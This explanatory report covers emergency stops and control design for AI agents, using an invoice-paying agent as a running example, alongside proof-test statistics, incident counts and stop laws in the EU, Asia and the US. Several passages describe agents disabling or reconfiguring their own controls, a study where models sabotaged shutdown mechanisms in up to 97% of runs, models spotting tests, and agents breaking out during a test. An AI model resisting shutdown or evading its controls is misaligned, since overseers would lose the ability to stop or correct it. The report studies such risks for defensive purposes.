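Most of these problems come from the model, whereas the agent program and the bank's systems are ordinary software. A daily payment limit enforced by the bank applies no matter how persuasive, faulty or hostile the model's output is. This check can stay the same when the model changes, and it is unlikely to share the model's mistakes. If the check is simple enough to verify, it can serve as the second channel in Littlewood and Rushby's bound.

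Hardware methods are worth keeping, but they cover only harms that a simple rule can describe. A daily spending limit, for example, cannot distinguish a correct £500 payment from a fraudulent one. These methods also require that agents cannot reach the control, which is harder to ensure when agents write, configure or administer a company's software.

**Controls written by agents.** Agents can write small programs well. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 48 programs that passed the entry test, 27 never failed on a million inputs, compared with six of the 27 student programs in the original experiment. But two or more of the agents' programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, against about 115 expected by chance. Many had made the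 same geometric mistake, using the circle through three points where the task required the smallest circle containing them.

Majority votes among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. About 68% of the possible trios never failed. Judging by the averages, nearly all the others failed on about 419 inputs each, because a majority vote corrects a mistake made by only one program but not one shared by two.

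LLM-generated programs may be most likely to fail together where a safety check matters most. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs from 12 models on 224 problems. Voting among the programs achieved less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when all the programs came from one model. Failures coincided more on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted values.

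Having a person write one of the redundant controls can help. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of programs in which the pair fails only if both programs fail. On one task, where each program failed on an average of one input in 10,000, a pair of human-written programs was 168 times as reliable as a single program. A pair of model-written programs was about 3,300 times as reliable, and a mixed pair about 6,300 times. If the programs had failed independently, a pair would have been 10,000 times as reliable. Mixed pairs did best in most comparisons, but the tasks were small programming puzzles, and the people had written their programs before AI assistance was common.

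**Configuring the control.** A check that works perfectly still enforces the wrong limit if an agent has entered the wrong one. If the invoice agent maintains the supplier list, it can add a false supplier, and payments to that supplier will pass every rule. An agent that updates the rules can also improve them without helping the whole system catch more. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rules' miss rate fell by 20%, but they caught nothing that any group of three AI reviewers had missed. An agent that writes rules from the cases AI reviewers flag could easily repeat this result.

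An agent with administrator rights can disable or replace a check. If one agent administers both a payment limit and a supplier check, it can disable both, so they would count as one inhibit under NASA's rule. Requiring a second agent's approval for such changes helps less than it seems to if both agents make the same mistakes.

A company can let agents propose changes to their controls but give only people the accounts that can apply them. It can also let an agent lower a payment limit or trigger a stop by itself but require a person to raise the limit or restart after a stop. These restrictions will cause some needless stops and leave people with work that agents could do faster. Without them, agents can gain the ability to change controls they couldn't change at first, as the company hands over more of its administration.

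| Hardware principle | Does it carry over? | Use with software agents |
|---|---|---|
| Default to stop | Yes | Refuse the action if a check, credential or approval is missing |
| Isolation | Yes | Keep the control, its settings and its administrator accounts out of every agent's reach |
| Small verified check | Yes | Enforce simple limits in ordinary code, and use other checks for harms that no simple rule describes |
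| Redundancy | With changes | Test the checks together and count the cases they all miss |
| Diversity | With changes | Combine different mechanisms, such as fixed rules and an AI reviewer |
| Failure rates taken from component data | No | Estimate a range for one exact configuration and mix of inputs, and do not rely on it against an attacker |

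## Independent testing and the legal duty to keep a stop working

A payment limit that no agent can change protects a company only if it works when a bad payment arrives. One test can show it works today, but showing that it will rarely fail takes far more trials. A company under pressure may skip them, so some lawmakers now want developers to prove to outsiders that they can shut their systems down.

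### How many trials a claim needs

If a stop fails on a fraction p of demands, the chance that it works in n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true figure is no higher than p, testers need so many trials that a stop this bad would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 / p

| Claimed probability of failure | Trials needed, with no failures | Time at one trial a minute |
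|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 300 | 5 hours |
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3 weeks |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 5.7 years |

A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7/p trials, or 4,700 for a claim of 10⁻³. Some bad designs would still pass at 95% confidence, including about five of every 100 stops that fail once in 1,000 demands, which would get through all 3,000 trials without a failure.

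The trials also have to resemble real demands. Pressing a button 3,000 times in two days tests a button that moved a minute ago, but in a real emergency the button may have sat untouched for a year while its grease dried. To test that case directly, the manufacturer would need 3,000 buttons that had each stood idle for a year.

Routine tests on one machine therefore prove little about rare failures. A monthly test for twenty years gives 240 trials, which, if all succeed, support a claim that the probability of failure is below about 1.3% per trial. The tests are still worth doing because they find existing faults. For lower probabilities, engineers have to combine tests with evidence from the design. If two channels fail independently, showing that each has a failure probability below 10⁻³ takes 6,000 trials in total, while showing a combined probability below 10⁻⁶ by testing them only as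 a pair would take 3 million. Sandia put two switches in series for this reason.

### What a good test covers

A test should follow the whole path from the demand to its effect. If a technician presses a stop button and watches a lamp on the safety relay, the test misses a welded contactor further along. The technician has to check that the motor has lost power.

Even a full-path test can miss a failed channel. With two contactors in series, a pass shows only that at least one works. Technicians have to test each contactor while the other is held closed. They also have to keep people away during the test, because the machine then has only one way to stop.

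The Lac-Mégantic disaster shows what can happen when one set of brakes is tested while another is holding the train. On 5 July 2013, a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, with too few hand brakes set to hold it. Canada's Transportation Safety Board found that the engineer had tested the hand brakes with the locomotives' air brakes still on, so the train stayed put and the test seemed to pass. According to Perez, firefighters dealing with a locomotive fire then shut the engine down, the air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where 47 people died.

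When each channel of a pair is tested once a year, testing them six months apart instead of on the same day lowers the average chance that independent faults disable both from (λT)²/3 to 5(λT)²/24, a reduction of 37.5% with no extra tests. It can also halve the risk from shared causes, because technicians can discover a shared fault every six months instead of every year. For the pair of valves with a beta factor of 12%, the total PFD falls from 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ to about 2.8 × 10⁻⁴. Technicians get that benefit only if they check the other valve at once when they find a fault in one. The Norwegian maintenance crews would have missed most of it because they repaired dampers one by one.

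Some faults are too rare to wait for, so testers create them. They cut a wire, freeze a sensor's reading or stop a heartbeat signal, then check that the system detects the fault. This is called *fault injection*, and the 3/p rule also applies to it. If a system detects all of 50 different injected faults, the result supports a claim that it detects at least 94% of faults like them. To support a claim of 99%, it would have to detect all of about 300. The injected faults have to be real, whereas most of the Chalmers tests only set fault flags by command.

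### Who should judge the tests

People who designed a stop may overlook the same mistake when they test it. IEC 61508 therefore requires an assessor who did not do the work, and asks for more distance as the stakes rise. It grades safety functions by *safety integrity level* (SIL), from 1 to 4:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Least independent assessor allowed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | Another person |
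| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | Another person, or another department if the design is new or complex |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | Another department, or another organisation if the design is new or complex |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Another organisation |

The "organisation" may belong to the same company if it has separate management and resources. Wolfgang reports that in 1968, the year of the Thule crash, Sandia executive vice president Jack Howard formed a similar group, the Independent Safety Assessment Group, and that a study led by the engineer Stan Spray grew into a review of the whole stockpile. The reviewers' options were to end airborne alert, modify the weapons or retire them.

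Spray's group also worked with Sandia's designers on the principles that later weapons followed. This put the group's knowledge to use, but assessors who help write the rules may be slower to notice what the rules leave out. The group's independence gave it no power over the military, which took decades to modify or retire the older weapons.

An outside assessor may need weeks to learn a plant that its own engineers know well, and may miss a fault that any of them would spot. But an assessor's usefulness depends on how many of the designers' remaining mistakes they find. If ten serious faults have survived the designers' own review, a colleague with the same training might find two and a less knowledgeable outsider five. Hiring the outsider may cost more than it saves for a simple door interlock, but it clearly doesn't for a reactor's shutdown system.

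Assessors' financial dependence on companies is harder to fix, because companies usually choose and pay their own assessors. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports his testimony and a state panel's proposals that California license auditors, revoke the licences of those who are not independent enough, and consider having the state assign auditors to companies.

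If the state assigned auditors, they would not fear losing a client, but the state would need enough expertise to choose them well. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has instead proposed that evaluators work inside AI companies, with the same access as employees and a right to publish. They would know the systems better than visiting auditors. Perez notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this, but that the arrangement rests on contracts rather than law, so a company could presumably end it.

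### Drills for software agents

ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, in which 79% lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks, the company behind the survey, sells data-security software and so has an interest in the result.

The company could run a drill for the invoice agent by registering one of its own accounts as a supplier and letting the agent start a series of £1 payments to it. Somebody then orders a stop without warning the staff on duty. The drill passes only if no payment arrives after the stop takes effect, and if the queue, the scheduler and any delegated agents hold no unfinished work. The company should also record how long the staff took.

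Unlike valves, software doesn't wear out with repeated testing, so a script can stop a copy of the agent 3,000 times in 50 hours. But the copy may lack the bank's real queue, or a forgotten credential that still works in the live system, so the company needs live drills as well. A live drill can do damage if the stop halts legitimate payments and nobody can restart them, so it is sensible to begin with one agent on a quiet afternoon.

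Drills should include the people who decide whether to stop the system. An opinion article in Gulf News describes OpenAI's rule for its most severe monitoring alerts: the activity should pause unless responders establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule makes stopping the default when staff don't answer or can't decide, much as a vehicle stops when it loses its heartbeat signal. An agent working at the invoice agent's pace could still take 900 more actions in those 30 minutes. A drill that sends a false alert at three in the morning would test whether the pause happens.

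After an update, the company has to decide what to test again. A new model version does not change the bank's block, so a short drill of the block may be enough. A new tool, account or delegated agent creates a route that earlier drills never covered, and the company should test that route before the agent can use it. A drill after every weekly update gives only 52 trials a year. Even if all of them passed and the system had barely changed, they would support a claim only that the failure rate is below about 6%.

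Test results are also harder to interpret when models recognise that they are being tested. Perez describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, with more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when told to allow the shutdown. Moving that instruction into the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above a user's message, made most models more likely to resist. In another benchmark, built from realistic and harmless situations, the comparable figure was about 16%. Perez cautions that models often suspect such experiments are tests, so neither figure shows how often they would resist in ordinary use.

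Suppose a model recognises 90% of 3,000 tests as tests and behaves well in those. Only the other 300 show how it behaves when it believes the situation is real, so a perfect record supports a claim that its failure rate in such situations is below 1%, rather than below 0.1%. If it recognises every test, the record supports no claim about how it behaves in those situations.

The company can avoid much of this difficulty by testing the control without relying on the model. A tester replaces the model with a script that tries to keep paying after the stop by retrying, switching accounts, starting copies of itself and asking for new credentials. If the bank refuses every attempt, the stop does not depend on the model obeying it. However, the script can try only the methods its author thought of, and a capable agent may find others.

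### What happened in 1,213 AI incidents

The best count of how often anyone stops a harmful AI system comes from an October 2026 study by Perez, in which about 80% of incidents had no stop. Perez drew the incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, which held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez set aside 80 to develop the coding rules. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex separately classified the other 1,400, and Perez excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm.

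Of the remaining 1,213 incidents, 972 had no stop. In the other 241, the stop came from:

- a company's own decision in 76 cases
- a government agency in 58
- a court in 41
- a platform or cloud provider in 34
- an automatic cut-off inside the system in 32.

The 80% figure is high partly because the study does not count withdrawing a system after the harm is over as a stop. For example, it records no stop for a 2016 case in which a security robot ran into a small child at a Californian shopping mall, although the mall took its robots out of service within days. Many accidents end within a second, and for those the figure reflects a lack of prevention more than a lack of stop buttons.

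Claude and Codex agreed in 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez settled the disagreements using rules fixed in advance and some personal judgement, mostly in favour of recording a stop. Settling them the other way would raise the share of cases without a stop to about 86%. Perez also checked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five. In those five, the two models had made the same mistakes despite coming from rival companies, as such models do in other tests.

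A stop was possible but absent in 632 of the 972 cases. In the study's most quoted finding, Perez attributes 506 of those gaps to missing legal authority. Perez acknowledges that this result depends heavily on a coding rule, which required the models to classify deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 cases.

For autonomous systems the pattern reverses, with 30 technical gaps and five legal ones. Fifteen of the 30 involved vehicles and eight involved robots. Only six involved software agents, which is too few to say much about a system like the invoice agent.

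Perez also searched forty laws, standards and company policies for binding duties or powers to stop an AI system, and found them in seven. That share depends on which documents were included, since thirteen are US state laws on companion chatbots and nine are technical standards or industry commitments, most of which are not binding. One of the seven, California's AI Transparency Act, requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output. Only three, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a system in operation.

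### Stop duties in Europe and Asia

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. The supplier must enable the person overseeing such a system to bring it to a safe halt "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Under Article 26(5), an organisation using the system must suspend it if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. An agent that pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

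As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the uses it lists, and from 2 August 2027 to AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A company should check the amended timetable before assuming that Article 14 already applies to it.

Perez points out that the Act does not define a safe state for these systems, and that no public authority may press the stop button. Authorities can order a company to withdraw or recall a system, which can include disabling it. The Commission can require the same of general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 14 itself sets no interval for testing the stop, so a supplier could comply on the day of sale with a button that fails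 a year later, although the Act's separate monitoring duties might reveal the fault.

The EU Machinery Regulation is stricter about outside checks than the Machinery Directive, which it replaces from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but for a short list of categories they must involve a *notified body*, an independent organisation approved by a member state. The list includes safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A camera that learns to recognise people and stops a robot when someone comes close would need the outside check, while an ordinary door switch would not. The wording leaves room for dispute about whether a camera that stopped learning before it left the factory needs the check.

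South Korea and Vietnam give public authorities more direct powers. The head of any central Korean agency can order a developer or provider to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and it must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because no particular agency is responsible for preparing it. Vietnam's law requires developers and providers to act after a serious incident and lets state agencies order a suspension.

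### American bills and California's order

The United States has no federal law of this kind. In September 2026 the heads of several large AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that relies on voluntary measures, including internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

The most specific bill in Congress is the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security would require developers to keep the ability to stop their systems, and could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100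 million in computing to train. If a company offers such a system to others, the bill applies only if the system earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year.

The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill appeared. An incident counts only if it happens outside "structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were in a test when they broke out. The department also could not order a stop until an incident had happened, even if it had been warned of one. The government would still depend on the company to carry out the order, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

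On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January; otherwise its supporters will have to introduce it again. Several related bills are also pending:

- The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for controlling agents.
- Tom Kean Jr, a Republican, introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in the House on 24 September. ITPro reports that the Senate had blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill of the same name eight days earlier.
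- The FRONTIER Act deals with audits and incident reports. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding certain duties of their own, but in November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stronger state laws stand.

California has gone further on testing. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials and outside experts to study emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models. The order does not itself require a shutoff, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). Two years earlier Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required one. The new order asked for a switch whose effectiveness an independent organisation would verify "on an ongoing basis", according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). That comes close to a legal duty to carry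 out proof tests.

The panel reported on 18 November. According to CalMatters, the panel's main proposals would require developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut them down, and would let state officials order an immediate shutdown if a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. These are recommendations, and the legislature can't take up new bills until it returns on 7 December.

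| Law or proposal | Who may stop the system or order a stop | Trigger | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing it | That person's judgement | Passed; start date under revision since 2025 |
| South Korea's informatisation act | Any central agency | Imminent harm to life or body | In force |
| Vietnam's AI law | Developers, providers and state agencies | A serious incident | In force |
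| US AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | A covered incident | In a House committee |
| California panel's proposal | State officials | An emergency | No bill yet |

### Who may press the button

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, near Boston. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes other riders passed him, and none pressed the marked stop button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. The man died ten days later.

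Perez uses the case to show that a stop can fail even when the equipment works and everyone present is allowed to use it. That button would have passed a proof test. If the people nearby press a button in only half of all emergencies, reducing the button's failure rate from one in 1,000 to one in a million makes almost no difference to how often the machine is stopped.

Boston's transit authority responded with a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. In July the same escalator trapped a second person, and this time someone stopped it within about two minutes. The campaign may have helped, or people may have remembered the death. Trained professionals hesitate as well. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but they do so only about 3% of the time, and the industry has turned to automatic warnings that are hard to ignore.

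Encouraging people to press emergency stop buttons also leads to wrongful stops. An escalator that stops abruptly can make riders fall. Washington's transit authority once left its escalator buttons unmarked because it feared pranks, and put up signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider. One British rail operator counted 219 malicious uses of passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay.

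Railways separate the right to raise an alarm from the decision to stop. On modern British trains, a passenger who pulls the alarm between stations alerts the driver, who can carry on to the next platform, where people can get out safely. This works only if passengers know that someone has heard them. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled train pulled the alarm, saw no response, and climbed out onto the track. Similarly, any employee at a California refinery may recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge may order one.

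For software agents, the right arrangement depends on how much harm a needless stop would do. If pausing the invoice agent costs £1,000 in delays and staff time, preventing one hour of fraud at the maximum rate would save about £3.6 million, enough to cover 3,600 needless pauses, so any employee in the finance department should be able to pause it. A needless stop of an agent that helps assign ambulances could kill someone, so a manual system should be ready to take over before anybody can switch it off.

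A government order can do much wider harm. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order because the order treated every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that had failed, and the government then issued another with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Shutting down a widely used AI model could likewise interrupt thousands of businesses that had nothing to do with the danger. Perez therefore proposes that emergency orders name the activity to be stopped, give reasons, expire unless the government renews them, and state the conditions for restarting.

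In March 2019, the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, before investigators had established the cause. It lifted the ban 20 months later, but each aircraft needed specified corrections before it could fly again. Companies can apply the same approach to their own agents by letting many people order a stop on weak evidence, but allowing only a few to approve a restart, and only after somebody has found the fault and tested the repair.
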